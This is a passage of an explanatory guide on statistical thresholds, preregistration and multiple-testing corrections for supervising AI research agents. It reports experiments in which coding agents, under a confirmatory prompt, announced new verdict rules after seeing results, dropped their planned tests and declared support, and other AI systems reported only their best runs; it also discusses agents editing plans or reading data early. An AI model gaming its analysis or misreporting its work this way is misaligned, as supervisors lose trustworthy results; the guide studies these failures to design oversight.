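The stricter threshold misses some real associations. Chen, Boehnke and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold for common variant GWAS*, simulated relaxing it to 5 × 10⁻⁷. The looser threshold found more real associations, but 18% of the additional findings were false in simulated studies of about 20,000 people, and 8% in those of more than 120,000. Chen and colleagues would keep the strict threshold where following up a finding is expensive, as with breeding laboratory animals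 to study a gene, and consider the looser one where follow-up is cheap.

The 5% threshold has survived a similar challenge. In 2018, several dozen researchers proposed lowering it to 0.005 for claims of new effects, arguing that a p-value just under 0.05 is weak evidence. They cited the Open Science Collaboration's replications in psychology, where 49% of original results with p-values below 0.005 replicated, compared with 24% of those between 0.005 and 0.05. Lakens and his co-authors replied that p-hacking may account for part of that gap, since it produces p-values just under the threshold, and that the benefit of a lower threshold would depend on the unknown share of tested hypotheses that are true. They also calculated that researchers would need 70% more participants to keep the same power, leaving less money for replications. They proposed instead that each researcher choose a threshold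 and justify it before collecting data. *Manipulating the Alpha Level Cannot Cure Significance Testing* rejects both proposals and recommends giving up significance tests.

The dispute continued in 2026. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) shows that the benefit of a lower threshold depends on what share of significant findings are true to begin with. By its formula, a tenfold reduction in the threshold doubles that share only if it starts at about 44%. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, estimate that a published result with a p-value of 0.05 has a 10 to 25% chance of being significant again in a replication of the same size, depending on the field. This supports the complaint about 0.05 but gives little support to 0.005. In experimental economics, the best of their three fields, an 80% chance of replication requires a p-value below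 0.00006. Vu and Faridani don't recommend that as a threshold and prefer evidence from several studies.

Meanwhile, practice has barely changed. Patra and Jha cite a preprint that found the proportion of biomedical papers with at least one p-value of 0.05 or less has stayed between 94% and 98% since 1998. Geneticists probably agreed more easily because they could count their tests and soon saw their findings replicate. Psychologists can't count the hypotheses their field has tried, so they still argue about the inputs. A supervisor who wants to change a rule has a stronger case with a measured failure and an estimate of how much the change would help.

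### Four philosophers on what makes a method trustworthy

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics who joined Lakens and colleagues in the dispute over 0.005, holds that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, meaning one that would probably have exposed any errors in it. *Statistical significance and its critics*, which she wrote with the statistician David Hand, argues that thresholds should suit the context. On this view, a supervisor should ask how likely an agent would be to fail each check if its claim were false. The best of 50 variants would probably beat the baseline on the original 1,000 questions even if no variant were actually better, so that comparison hardly tests the claim.

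Helen Longino, in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), treats objectivity as a property of communities. On her account, a claim gains standing when it withstands criticism from people who do not share its author's assumptions. This requires public venues for criticism, common standards, and a community that responds to its critics. A supervisor who agreed with her would show the agent's plan and records to outsiders and require a written answer to each objection. Reviewers built on the same language model as the agent would hardly count as outsiders, since they would probably share its assumptions.

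Paul Feyerabend argued in *Against Method* (1975) that scientists have broken every rule of method at some point, and that science sometimes advanced because they did. His main example was Galileo, who defended the motion of the Earth against apparently strong evidence, partly with a telescope that his contemporaries had reason to distrust. Feyerabend used the slogan "anything goes" to mock philosophers who insisted on a universal rule. A supervisor can apply his argument by letting agents request exceptions, and by occasionally following up a study that the rules rejected to see whether the rules exclude good work.

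Sabina Leonelli, in *Rethinking Reproducibility as a Criterion for Research Quality* (2018), objects to reproducibility as a single standard for all research. Anyone with the code can repeat a computer simulation exactly, but nobody can repeat an anthropologist's year in a village, so readers must judge that work by how carefully the anthropologist documented the circumstances and her own part in them. The example study should therefore re-run exactly, but if an agent has interviewed patients about their care, a supervisor should ask for a detailed record of whom it spoke to, what it asked and why.

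Mayo's and Feyerabend's advice can conflict, since an agent can write a plausible argument for an exception to any rule. One compromise is to enforce the rules leniently while the agent is exploring and strictly once it claims to have found something.

### Methods without a rule and rules for slow work

Sometimes an agent will use a sound method that no norm covers. Physicists already face this problem with machine learning. Their usual correction for searching in many places assumes that the analyst is looking for a signal of fixed shape, but a flexible model can fit chance bumps anywhere in the data. Grosso and colleagues explain that physicists can still calibrate such a search by running the whole procedure on simulated data without a signal, though this takes a lot of computation if they have to retrain the model each time.

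When an agent uses an unfamiliar method, the supervisor can ask which error it guards against and then try it on tasks with known answers. The supervisor shouldn't reject the method just because no rule mentions it, since that would waste good work, but accepting it on the agent's explanation alone would let the agent write its own rules. The agent may propose a rule, but someone with no stake in the result should approve it, and the new rule should apply only to studies whose results nobody has seen.

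Other norms depend on analysis being slow and laborious. It took an entire field to produce Rosenfeld's 100,000 bumps a year. A single agent that ran one comparison every five minutes would reach that number in about a year, and a hundred agents in less than four days. Even with a threshold of five standard deviations, those hundred agents would produce about three false discoveries a year. But faster, easier analysis also makes it reasonable to demand more. Few reviewers would have asked a human team to repeat its analysis in twenty different ways, but an agent can do it overnight.

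### Judging a claim by the attempts to refute it

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, propose that when an agent helps produce a claim from existing data, reviewers should judge the claim by how seriously the agent tried to refute it. The agent should suggest other explanations and run the checks most likely to expose a claim that rests on, say, a measurement error or an arbitrary choice of analysis. A result would be incomplete without the best attempt to falsify it. Fa and Culjak argue that scientists always knew such checks were valuable but, under pressure to publish, usually wrote the paper instead of running one more. An agent can run the checks with almost no effort, so there is little excuse for leaving them out.

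To show the danger, they gave two agents the same US health survey and opposite goals. Agent A had to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and Agent B had to find no such link. Both had to make defensible choices. Agent A found a small association with a p-value of 0.0006, below even the proposed 0.005 threshold. Agent B found none (p = 0.855).

The demonstration is weaker than it looks because the prompts dictated much of each analysis, including whether to account for how the survey sampled people. The experiment therefore shows little about what agents do unprompted. The two results also don't really contradict each other. Agent A estimated that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every additional 10 nanomoles per litre of vitamin D. Agent B's 95% confidence interval for the same difference in vitamin D runs from 0.050 points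 lower to 0.060 higher, so it includes Agent A's estimate and is too wide to rule out the association. Still, someone who read only one of the two reports would not have known how much the result depended on the choice of analysis.

Fa and Culjak acknowledge that re-analysing old data can't replace a new experiment, and they would treat agents' findings in empirical science as hypotheses until an experiment confirms them. They cite POPPER, a system that designs a series of statistical tests to refute a hypothesis, to show that the approach is feasible, but POPPER too works only with existing databases. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) makes the related demand that an agent be able to state the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold.

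In practice, it is difficult to measure how hard an agent tried to refute a claim. If a supervisor counts attempts, the agent can supply dozens of easy ones. A true claim that faces enough checks will fail one by chance, so a single failure can't be decisive. It would be safer to let a person or a separately built agent choose the checks, and to plant known flaws in some studies to see how many the checks catch.

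### Choosing rules for the example study

A supervisor could choose the rules for the example study as follows.

1. State the claim and the cost of getting it wrong. The agent claims that its variant will answer new questions better than the baseline. If the laboratory can easily switch back, a 5% threshold may be enough. If other teams will build on the result, the supervisor should be stricter.
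2. Collect the rules of the field, and those of any other field with the same problem. Machine learning supplies the shared test set. Because the agent searched among 50 variants, the supervisor borrows the correction for the number of tries from genetics.
3. Ask which error each rule prevents and whether anyone has measured how well it does so. A higher score on the original questions does not guard against picking a lucky variant, so the supervisor also requires a test on fresh questions.
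4. Check what each rule assumes about cost. Next time the agent could try 5,000 variants, so the correction has to use the actual number.
5. Write the rules down with a date before the agent starts, and name the person who may change them. The agent may ask for a change, but it takes effect only in later studies.
6. Have someone other than the agent choose an attempt at refutation. For instance, the supervisor could run the unchanged baseline 50 times with different random numbers and take the best score, then repeat the exercise many times. If that best score often reaches 730, luck is enough to explain the agent's gain.

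## Fixing the analysis plan before the results are seen

Preregistration, or recording a dated plan before seeing the results, goes back to the clinical trial registers of the 1960s, as Maziarz recounts in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*. At first, these registers only helped doctors recruit patients. People later realised they could also discourage researchers from burying disappointing results. Clinical trials must now be registered by law, and some leading psychology and economics journals also require registration.

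A test with a 5% threshold has a false-positive rate of 5% only if the researcher would have run the same test whatever the data looked like. Readers can't tell from a finished paper whether that was the case, but they can compare the paper with a dated plan. Journals usually have to trust that human researchers wrote the plan before they looked at the data. The supervisor of an AI research agent can often make sure of this by withholding the data until the agent has handed in its plan.

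### The procedure for an agent

1. The agent writes the plan. It states the hypothesis, the data, the cases it will exclude, the primary measure (the one outcome that decides the question), the analysis and the verdict rule, which specifies in advance which results will count as support.
2. The supervisor stores a dated copy where the agent cannot change it, such as a public registry or a server to which the agent has no write access. If the only copy is in the agent's working folder, the agent can edit both the file and its date.
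3. Only then does the supervisor release the data.
4. The agent logs every departure from the plan when it happens, with the reason and a note of which results it had already seen.
5. Someone other than the agent compares the report with the plan. Every planned analysis should appear in the report, and every unplanned one should carry a label.

The log matters because some departures from the plan improve a study. Maziarz cites the psychologist Daniël Lakens, who argues that researchers should sometimes depart from their plan, for instance when the data violate an assumption of the planned test. If a tenth of the answer files turn out to be corrupt, the agent should report the problem and adapt its analysis. A change made before the agent saw any scores is much less worrying than the same change made afterwards.

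In a registered report, researchers send their plan to a journal, reviewers criticise it, and the journal agrees to publish the study whatever the results, provided that the researchers follow the plan. This removes much of the reason to hunt for a positive result. A supervisor can create a similar arrangement by approving an agent's plan and promising to accept its report whatever the result. An agent that has to try again after every null result will eventually report a positive one.

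### A plan for the example study

In the example study, the agent has already tried 50 variants on 1,000 questions and picked the best. A plan written now can't turn that search into a test, but the agent can plan a second study that tests the winning variant on new questions.

| Field | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The winning variant, unchanged, answers more new questions correctly than the baseline. |
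| Data | 2,000 new questions from the same source, which the supervisor holds and the agent has not seen. |
| Exclusions | A question drops out only if two people who have not seen either system's answers agree that the answer key is wrong. A refusal, crash or time-out counts as a wrong answer. |
| Primary measure | The variant's number of correct answers minus the baseline's. |
| Analysis | One run of each system with the settings in an attached file, then a 95% confidence interval for the difference, pairing the answers question by question. |
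| Verdict rule | Support, if the whole interval is above zero. Otherwise, evidence against a 3-point gain, if the whole interval is below 3 percentage points. Otherwise, inconclusive. |
| Other analyses | Results by topic, which the report will label as exploratory. |

Suppose that exactly one of the two systems is right on a fifth of the questions, or 400 of the 2,000. The confidence interval then extends about 39 questions on either side of the observed difference. A lead of 40 or more correct answers would count as support, a lead of 20 or fewer as evidence against a 3-point gain, and anything in between as inconclusive. If the variant came out 25 answers ahead, the rule would make the result inconclusive, whereas an agent without a rule could plausibly describe it as either a modest improvement or a failure to replicate.

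The supervisor can also calculate how many questions to use. If the variant is truly 3 points better, 2,000 questions give about an 85% chance of a verdict of support, and 1,000 give about a 56% chance. The real gain is probably smaller than 3 points, because the agent picked the variant that looked best out of 50. The supervisor should therefore use more questions if the budget allows.

### Further fields from a template for AI experiments

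Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes a longer template. She designed it for experiments in which AI agents are the subjects, as when researchers put language models through economic games or moral dilemmas to see how they behave. The researcher who fills in her template is a person. In the example study the agent is the researcher, but the system that it studies probably contains a language model too, so most of the fields carry over:

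- the exact version of each model, the date of access, and settings such as the degree of randomness and the limits on length, time and retries, because a provider can change a model without changing its name;
- the complete wording of every prompt, since small changes in wording can change the answers;
- the treatment of refusals and malformed answers, and, if a language model marks the answers, that model's version and instructions;
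- the history of trial runs, including how many prompts and which models the researchers tried and whether early results shaped the hypothesis;
- every variation that the researchers will run as a robustness check, with a commitment to report them all;
- for studies in stages, the rule for moving from one stage to the next, such as switching to harder questions if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90%;
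- a statement that data collection has not begun.

For the example study, the history of trial runs is the most important addition, because the agent must then mention the other 49 variants. A supervisor should also add the research agent's model version and instructions. An agent told to find an improvement may write a different report from one told to test whether there is one.

Vaccaro demonstrates the need for such detail with an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which made 2,430 versions of the experiment. On an index where zero means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ran from below zero to above 1. A researcher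 could pick three models from different companies that all showed human-like anchoring and present this as a robust finding. Part of the range comes from the questions, since each version used only one of the five, but a reader who saw a single version would still have little idea of what the others showed.

The economist John Horton and his colleagues doubt that preregistration has much point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro quotes this objection but draws the opposite conclusion, because high costs used to limit how many versions a researcher could try, and when that limit disappears something else has to replace it. She also argues that publishing the code is not enough, because it lets anyone re-run the published version but doesn't show which other versions the researchers tried first. Her argument is stronger for agents than for people, because an agent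 can try far more versions and can write a plan in minutes.

### What preregistration changed in human research

In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology, all that they could find up to November 2018, with 152 ordinary papers. According to the preprint, they found the ordinary papers by searching 633 journals for phrases about testing a hypothesis. They looked only at the first hypothesis in each paper, which was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

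Fixed plans don't account for all of that gap. In a registered report, the journal also commits to publishing the result, so null results that would otherwise have gone unpublished appear in print. Researchers may also choose the format for riskier hypotheses. Scheel and colleagues suggest that less selective publication, fewer false positives or both may explain the difference, but their comparison can't show how much each contributes.

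Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had registered a primary outcome before publication.

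Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their primary outcome after seeing the results, about half of the 25 could have reported a success, which is close to the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin also checked several rival explanations. Comparing a new drug with an effective existing one would have made a benefit harder to show, but the later trials were no more likely to do this. Of the later trials, 64% used a placebo, compared with 60% of the earlier ones. A tendency to publish only successes also could not easily explain a fall in the number of successes. However, fewer good heart drugs may have been in development after 2000, and since every later trial registered and no earlier one did, the comparison cannot separate registration from anything else that changed at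 the time. In addition, the start years in the paper show that 18 of the 25 later trials began before ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register, opened in 2000. These trials registered while they were already under way, so they are weaker evidence about plans made before any data exist.

Registration can also leave a lot undecided. According to Maziarz, ClinicalTrials.gov did not at first require researchers to state their primary outcome or their analysis. Maziarz also describes a study of field experiments in economics by Brodeur and colleagues, who used 15,992 test statistics to compare preregistrations with and without an analysis plan. They concluded that a sufficiently detailed plan can meaningfully reduce p-hacking, because it limits what a researcher can change after learning whether a result is significant.

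Even a detailed plan is of little use if nobody compares it with the report. The COMPare project at Oxford did this for trials in leading medical journals, looking for outcome switching, where authors drop a planned outcome or add a new one without telling the reader. When it found a case, it wrote to the journal to ask for a correction. Maziarz cites a similar finding from psychology, that about half of preregistered experiments failed to report every hypothesis in the plan. He judges that preregistration reduces selective publication and makes p-hacking harder, but that the size of the benefit is uncertain and depends on how strict the plan is.

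### Plans and verdicts in an experiment on agents

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, tested what coding agents do when a user wants a particular answer. They gave Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5) data that 73 human teams had already analysed, and asked whether more immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits. In each run, the agent wrote a plan, analysed the data and chose a verdict on the hypothesis.

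Each agent completed 20 runs under each of three prompts. The default prompt was only an instruction to test the hypothesis. The biased prompt added that the agent was a social scientist who believed the hypothesis and favoured tougher immigration laws. The confirmatory prompt was an instruction to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. The methods section instead describes the confirmatory prompt as an instruction to audit an earlier null result, so it is not entirely clear what the agents read.

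The researchers first compared how many statistical models each plan implied with how many the agent ran under the default prompt. They did the same for a random sample of 20 human teams.

| | Models planned (average) | Models run (average) | Models run (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams | 9.8 | 15.9 | 1–54 |
| Claude Code | 20.3 | 52.9 | 14–107 |
| Codex | 18.6 | 17.9 | 2–58 |

Claude Code ran more than twice as many models as it had planned. Some of the extra models were probably robustness checks that the plan mentioned but the researchers didn't count, because they calculated the planned number only from the outcomes and immigration measures in each plan. Codex seems to have kept to its plans on average, but three of its runs stopped after two models, although every plan implied at least 14. A supervisor should therefore compare each report with its own plan, since averages can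 hide runs with too many or too few models.

The verdicts varied much more than the estimates did.

| Agent and prompt | Plans with a verdict rule | Estimates that significantly favoured the hypothesis | Verdicts of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, default | 11 of 20 | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code, confirmatory | 8 of 20 | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex, default | 0 of 20 | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
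| Codex, confirmatory | 3 of 20 | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

The paper reports in one passage that 12 of Claude Code's default plans had a rule, but it gives 11 everywhere else, which agrees with its count of nine plans without one. The biased prompt is missing from the table because it had little effect. Verdicts of support rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, and chance could explain both changes.

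Under the confirmatory prompt, Claude Code's estimates moved only slightly, by an amount chance could explain, but the share of its verdicts that were supportive rose from 10% to 90%. Someone who checked only the estimates would have concluded that the prompt had almost no effect.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to plans that left out a verdict rule. At least 10 of the 12 confirmatory plans without a rule ended in support, compared with 2 of the 9 default plans without one. But this can't be the whole explanation, because only three fewer confirmatory plans than default plans had a rule. Subtracting from the totals shows that at least 6 of the 8 confirmatory plans with a rule also ended in support, compared with none of the 11 default plans with a rule.

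The rules in the confirmatory plans were easier to satisfy than those written under the default prompt, and the agent mostly ignored them. Six default plans required a certain number of effects to be in the right direction, for example significant negative effects on at least four of six outcomes, but only two confirmatory plans did. The number of conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan fell from ten to two. In one run, Claude Code announced a new counting rule after seeing that 16 of its 18 main estimates were in the wanted direction. In another, it set aside the test its own plan required and relied on a looser one.

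A verdict rule in the plan is therefore not enough if the agent also applies it. It would be safer for the supervisor, or a short script that the supervisor wrote beforehand, to apply the rule to the estimates. The supervisor also has to read the rule before approving it. Under the confirmatory prompt, Codex more often used rules that counted the hypothesis as supported if either the number of immigrants or the rate of new arrivals had a significant negative effect. An agent can follow such a rule exactly, but accepting either of two results can nearly double the false-positive rate.

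The instructions also did not require a verdict rule, although they listed other things that every plan had to specify, from the target population to the sensitivity analyses. This omission may be why none of Codex's default plans had a verdict rule. Adding it as a required field takes almost no work, and a script can reject any plan that leaves the field blank.

The experiment is evidence that a user can steer an agent's verdict, not that agents lean towards positive results on their own. Claude Code was told to select favourable results, and it did. Of the 72 human teams, 8 supported the hypothesis, and Claude Code supported it at a similar rate with the default prompt, although the prompt also told the agents that an earlier study had found no general effect. The large change occurred in one agent, with one prompt and one research question, and Alizadeh and colleagues leave open whether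 other agents would behave the same way. A supervisor who receives a report from someone else's agent should still ask to see the prompt as well as the plan.

### Vague plans

A plan can meet every formal requirement and still barely constrain the analysis. Maziarz quotes the methodologist Jelte Wicherts and his colleagues, who hold that a plan should describe every step, allow only one interpretation of each, and exclude any further steps. Few real plans come close to this standard. Maziarz also cites a study that compared 300 psychology papers with their preregistrations and found that the plans often lacked methodological detail and that researchers often departed from them without disclosing it.

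Carelessness is only part of the reason. Maziarz also describes researchers who followed a preregistered clinical trial in the Netherlands and saw the medical team make some decisions without considering any alternative. The team could not have put those decisions in the plan because it didn't know it was making them. An agent may have the same difficulty. In the example study, it might strip punctuation from the answers before marking them without recognizing this as a choice, even though it could change which system scores higher.

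Before releasing the real data, a supervisor can quickly check whether the plan is vague by having two separate agents carry it out on the same invented practice data. If they get different numbers, the plan left something open, and the agent that wrote the plan can then fix it. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because agents built on the same language model may fill a gap in the same way.

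According to Data Colada, a blog by Simmons and his two *False-Positive Psychology* co-authors, p-hacking is inevitable when a researcher hopes for a particular result, it is unclear exactly how to analyse the data, and the researcher has not planned the analysis perfectly in advance. An agent told to find an improvement meets the first condition from the start, so its supervisor can do most about the other two, by insisting on an analysis plan with no gaps.

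### Plans written after a trial run

Another way around preregistration is to try many analyses first and then register the one that worked. To counter this, Vaccaro's template includes a history of trial runs and a statement that data collection has not begun. She concedes that a dishonest researcher can lie in both, but argues that a public record makes lying riskier. This deterrent depends on the researcher having a reputation to lose, which an AI agent may not have.

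Withholding the data from agents until the plan is fixed is more reliable than a signed statement. Alizadeh and colleagues told their agents not to run analyses while planning. The data were in the agents' working folder, and the paper mentions no other barrier. Nothing suggests that the agents cheated, but a supervisor with only the finished plan could not have known whether they had. Auditing the research log can show whether an agent opened the data early, though preventing early access is simpler.

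Withholding data works only if the agent cannot get them elsewhere. If the example study used a public set of questions, the agent could download it, or the questions and answers might have been in its language model's training data. Published papers in the training data may also have reported the results of old surveys. A plan for such data still records what the agent intended to do, but nobody can be sure that the agent had not been exposed to the results. Data collected after the date on the plan avoid this problem.

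### Plans chosen for the result they will give

Maziarz points out that researchers often know which design is likely to produce the result they want and can preregister that one, which he calls pre-hacking. Even a perfect plan does not prevent this. For example, some older antihistamines cause a dry mouth, so patients in the control group who take a sugar pill may guess that they aren't getting the drug. If they take a placebo that also dries the mouth, more of them may believe they are being treated and report feeling better, which makes the drug look less effective. A company could honestly preregister a trial with the sugar pill, follow its plan exactly and report a larger benefit than the other placebo would have shown.

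His main concern is that a whole field fills up with careful, preregistered studies that disagree. Journals reward results that differ from published ones, and small changes in design often change a result, so teams have a reason to register designs that will contradict earlier work.

Maziarz seems right that preregistration will not solve the replication crisis, but few defenders of preregistration claim it could do so alone. He accepts that it can make individual studies more credible. His argument is more troubling when applied to agents than to people, because an agent's language model has been trained on much of the literature and may be good at predicting which design will work. A thousand agents could each register one honest plan, and the supervisor could notice only the plans that succeeded.

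The supervisor can keep a list of every plan the agents register, so that the failures stay visible. Someone without a stake in the result can choose the primary analysis. Or the agent can propose several analyses it considers equally defensible, and the supervisor can draw one at random after approving them all. The draw doesn't help if every proposal is biased in the same direction, so a separately built agent should ideally contribute some of them. For the example study, the supervisor should check most carefully where the 2,000 new questions come from, because an agent that knows its variant does well on geography could ask for a source with many geography questions.

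### Poor theories and exploratory work

Another objection is that preregistration addresses the wrong problem. Maziarz summarises an argument by Aba Szollosi and colleagues (2020) that a result's credibility depends on how well a theory explains the phenomenon, not on the correct use of statistical tests. On this view, psychologists should work on better theories. An agent could flawlessly preregister a test of whether a question-answering system does better with its instructions in capital letters, but the result would teach us little.

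This objection is partly right, because better theories and strict plans each achieve much less without the other. The earlier formula gives the share of positive findings that are true. Assuming 80% power and strict plans that cut the false-positive rate from 60% to 5%, that share rises from 13% to 64% if 10% of the agent's hypotheses are true, but only from about 1% to 14% if 1% are.

Defenders of preregistration can therefore accept that it does not improve theories and still insist on it for testing them. Maziarz cites Klaus Oberauer and Stephan Lewandowsky, who hold that tests of a theory need preregistration and exploratory research does not. Lakens adds that a plan lets other people judge whether the test could have proved the prediction wrong. The psychologist Mark Rubin disagrees, arguing that researchers can demonstrate their integrity in other ways. For an agent, a complete log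 of its work might be one. Rubin also argues that a plan helps outsiders judge a test only if no departures from it are allowed, which is a good reason to apply the verdict rule strictly and to report separately any result that came from a changed plan.

Preregistration could also discourage discovery, because many interesting findings come from noticing something that nobody planned to look for. Vaccaro replies that researchers can still explore and report what they find, as long as they label it as exploration. A surprising result that they later confirm in a preregistered study is also more convincing than one they claim to have predicted. Rubin and Chris Donkin argue that exploratory tests can be more trustworthy than confirmatory ones, because researchers who are only exploring have less reason to force a significant result. That may be true of a curious scientist, but an agent told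 to find an improvement has a reason to force one even when it is exploring.

The search through 50 variants in the example study was useful exploration because it gave the agent a reasonable candidate. A report that called the search exploration and listed all 50 scores would be honest. It would be misleading only if the agent presented the winning variant's 73% score as though it had planned to test that variant all along.

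## Statistical thresholds when an agent can run thousands of tests

The agent in the example study chose its winning variant using the same 1,000 questions on which that variant scored 73%. A 5% significance threshold does not correct for this selection, because that false-positive rate applies to a single planned test, not to the best result of a long search.

### How repeated testing removes the guarantee

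Suppose an agent runs k independent tests of effects that do not exist, using a significance threshold of 0.05. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^k. That is 64% for 20 tests, 92% for 50 and 99.4% for 100.

Tests on the same data are rarely independent, and the correlation between them affects the chance of at least one false positive. With 20 tests at a 5% threshold, that chance would be 5% if all the tests were copies of one another. It would be about 34% if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and the tests were one-sided. Whatever the correlation, the chance cannot exceed 5% times the number of tests.

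Correlation between tests makes false positives occur together, so more searches produce none and some produce a whole cluster, while the average stays at one in every 20 tests. An agent's finding may hold up in ten similar analyses because one accident in the data produced all ten results.

### How much of the example agent's gain could be luck

Suppose all 50 variants have a true accuracy of 70%. On 1,000 questions, the standard error, the typical size of chance variation in a score, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or 1.45 percentage points. The best of 50 independent scores is on average 2.25 standard errors above the true accuracy, at about 73.3%. The agent reported 73%, so its gain is about what luck alone would produce.

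This calculation assumes that the variants make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful because they are versions of one system and will often get the same questions wrong. The supervisor can measure the overlap by counting the questions that only one of two systems gets right. For two independent systems that are each 70% accurate, that count would be about 420 of the 1,000. If the count is d, the best variant's average lead from luck shrinks to about 3.3 × √(d / 420) points.

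| Questions on which any two systems disagree | Average lead of the best variant from luck alone | Chance that luck gives a lead of at least 30 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 420 | 3.3 points | 56% |
| 300 | 2.8 points | 43% |
| 200 | 2.2 points | 25% |
| 100 | 1.6 points | 4% |

The table assumes that luck also affects the baseline's score and that every pair of systems disagrees equally often. On these figures, a lead of 30 questions is poor evidence of an improvement if the systems disagree on 200 questions or more, but is unlikely to be luck if they disagree on only 100. A supervisor therefore needs the answers from all 50 variants, and the claimed improvement is unproven if the agent kept only the winner's.

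### Correcting for a known number of tests

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, as geneticists do. With 50 variants, each p-value has to be below 0.05 / 50 = 0.001, and the chance of even one false positive stays at or below 5% however the tests are correlated. The supervisor needs to know only how many tests the agent ran. However, the stricter threshold makes the agent miss more real improvements, as the next table shows for a variant that is truly 3 points better than a baseline of exactly 70%.

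| Variants tried | Threshold for each | Correct answers needed out of 1,000 | Chance of detecting the gain | Questions needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 729 | 54% | 1,800 |
| 50 | 0.001 | 748 | 11% | 3,900 |
| 5,000 | 0.00001 | 765 | under 1% | 6,400 |

If the number of questions is fixed, the correction makes a modest improvement almost impossible to detect. But the number of questions needed grows slowly with the number of variants, and testing 5,000 variants requires less than four times as many questions as testing one. An agent that can test thousands of variants can probably run more questions too, if the supervisor can find them.

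Bonferroni is stricter than it needs to be when tests overlap. In the earlier case of 100 disagreements, the winning variant's p-value was about 0.003, which is above the threshold of 0.001 even though luck would produce such a lead only 4% of the time. This is partly because the p-value also includes the chance of a variant being 30 questions worse.

Controlling the false-discovery rate, the expected share of declared effects that are false, is more lenient than the Bonferroni correction. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the 50 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.001, the next with 0.002, and so on up to 0.05 for the last. The supervisor finds the largest p-value within its limit and accepts that variant and every variant with a smaller p-value. If ten variants had p-values just under 0.01, all ten would pass, whereas Bonferroni would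 reject them all.

At this setting, up to 5% of the accepted variants will be false on average, provided that the tests are independent or positively related. This suits a search for candidates that the laboratory will test again, but it is a poor basis for announcing a single winner, because the guarantee covers the accepted variants as a group. An agent could also easily exploit the procedure by adding 50 comparisons that are certain to succeed, such as the baseline against a system that answers at random. There would then be 100 tests, and the best of the real variants would need a p-value of only about 0.025 to be accepted. The supervisor therefore has to know which tests the agent ran, as well as how many.

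### Finding out how many tests there were

An informal experiment shows that an agent can report a chance pattern as a finding when it doesn't correct for the number of tests it has run. Kucharski, in *The era of the statisticAIn?*, gave Claude Code a randomly generated dataset of 100 people with five demographic characteristics and six behaviours, and asked for interesting patterns. Claude Code reported that better-educated people had fewer leisure activities, with a p-value of 0.019. When Kucharski pointed out that it had made many comparisons, it estimated that it had run about 25 tests, corrected the p-value to 0.475 and withdrew the finding.

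The agent supplied that count itself, and only when challenged. Eleven variables make 55 pairs, so the "all pairwise correlations and group comparisons" it had described could have involved many more than 25 tests. The correction happened to reach the right verdict anyway, but it would have failed in a new session with the same data, where Claude Code reported that women had twice as many leisure activities as men, with a p-value of 0.0001. Multiplied by 55, that is still only 0.0055. The earlier session had not mentioned this difference, so one of the two had probably skipped a test or miscalculated, and correcting for the number of tests cannot fix a wrong p-value.

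A record of what an agent ran is a better source for the number of tests than its finished report. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* describes two AI scientist systems that ran experiments several times and reported only the best outcome. According to causalinf's *Claude Code 50*, Claude Code keeps a file of its work on a project, including work it abandoned. A supervisor could have a script count the comparisons in such a file.

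The count of tests should cover everything that could have become the reported result, including variants the agent dropped halfway, searches in earlier sessions, and tests run by other agents working on the same question. If 100 agents each try 50 variants and the laboratory publishes the best result, the correction should account for all 5,000 variants, even if each agent already corrected for its own 50.

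Searches that take little effort also weaken robustness checks, in which economists repeat an analysis with small changes to reassure readers. ABC Color's *La inteligencia artificial pone a prueba el rigor de la ciencia económica* (2026) reports an estimate by Nic Fishman of Harvard and Gabriel Sekeres of Cornell that the number of checks needed to establish a result would rise from 50 for human work to an unworkable 7,000 for AI systems. In *editorial screening when science is cheap*, dyb summarises an analysis that recommends journals audit a set of analyses that the researchers committed to in advance and a machine then ran, instead of demanding thousands of checks.

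### Checking results as they come in

An agent can also repeat a test by rechecking the same study as data accumulate. Suppose it tests the winning variant on 2,000 new questions, checks the result after every 400 and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. These five checks raise the false-positive rate to about 14%. With unlimited checks and unlimited questions, a false positive is eventually certain.

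Medical trials limit false positives from repeated looks at the data by planning the interim looks and using a stricter threshold at each. With five equally spaced looks, a threshold of about 0.016 at each one brings the overall false positive rate back to 5%. The study then needs about a fifth more questions for the same chance of detecting a real gain, though it may stop early and use fewer if the effect is large. The supervisor has to fix the number and timing of the looks beforehand and make sure the agent cannot see the scores between them.

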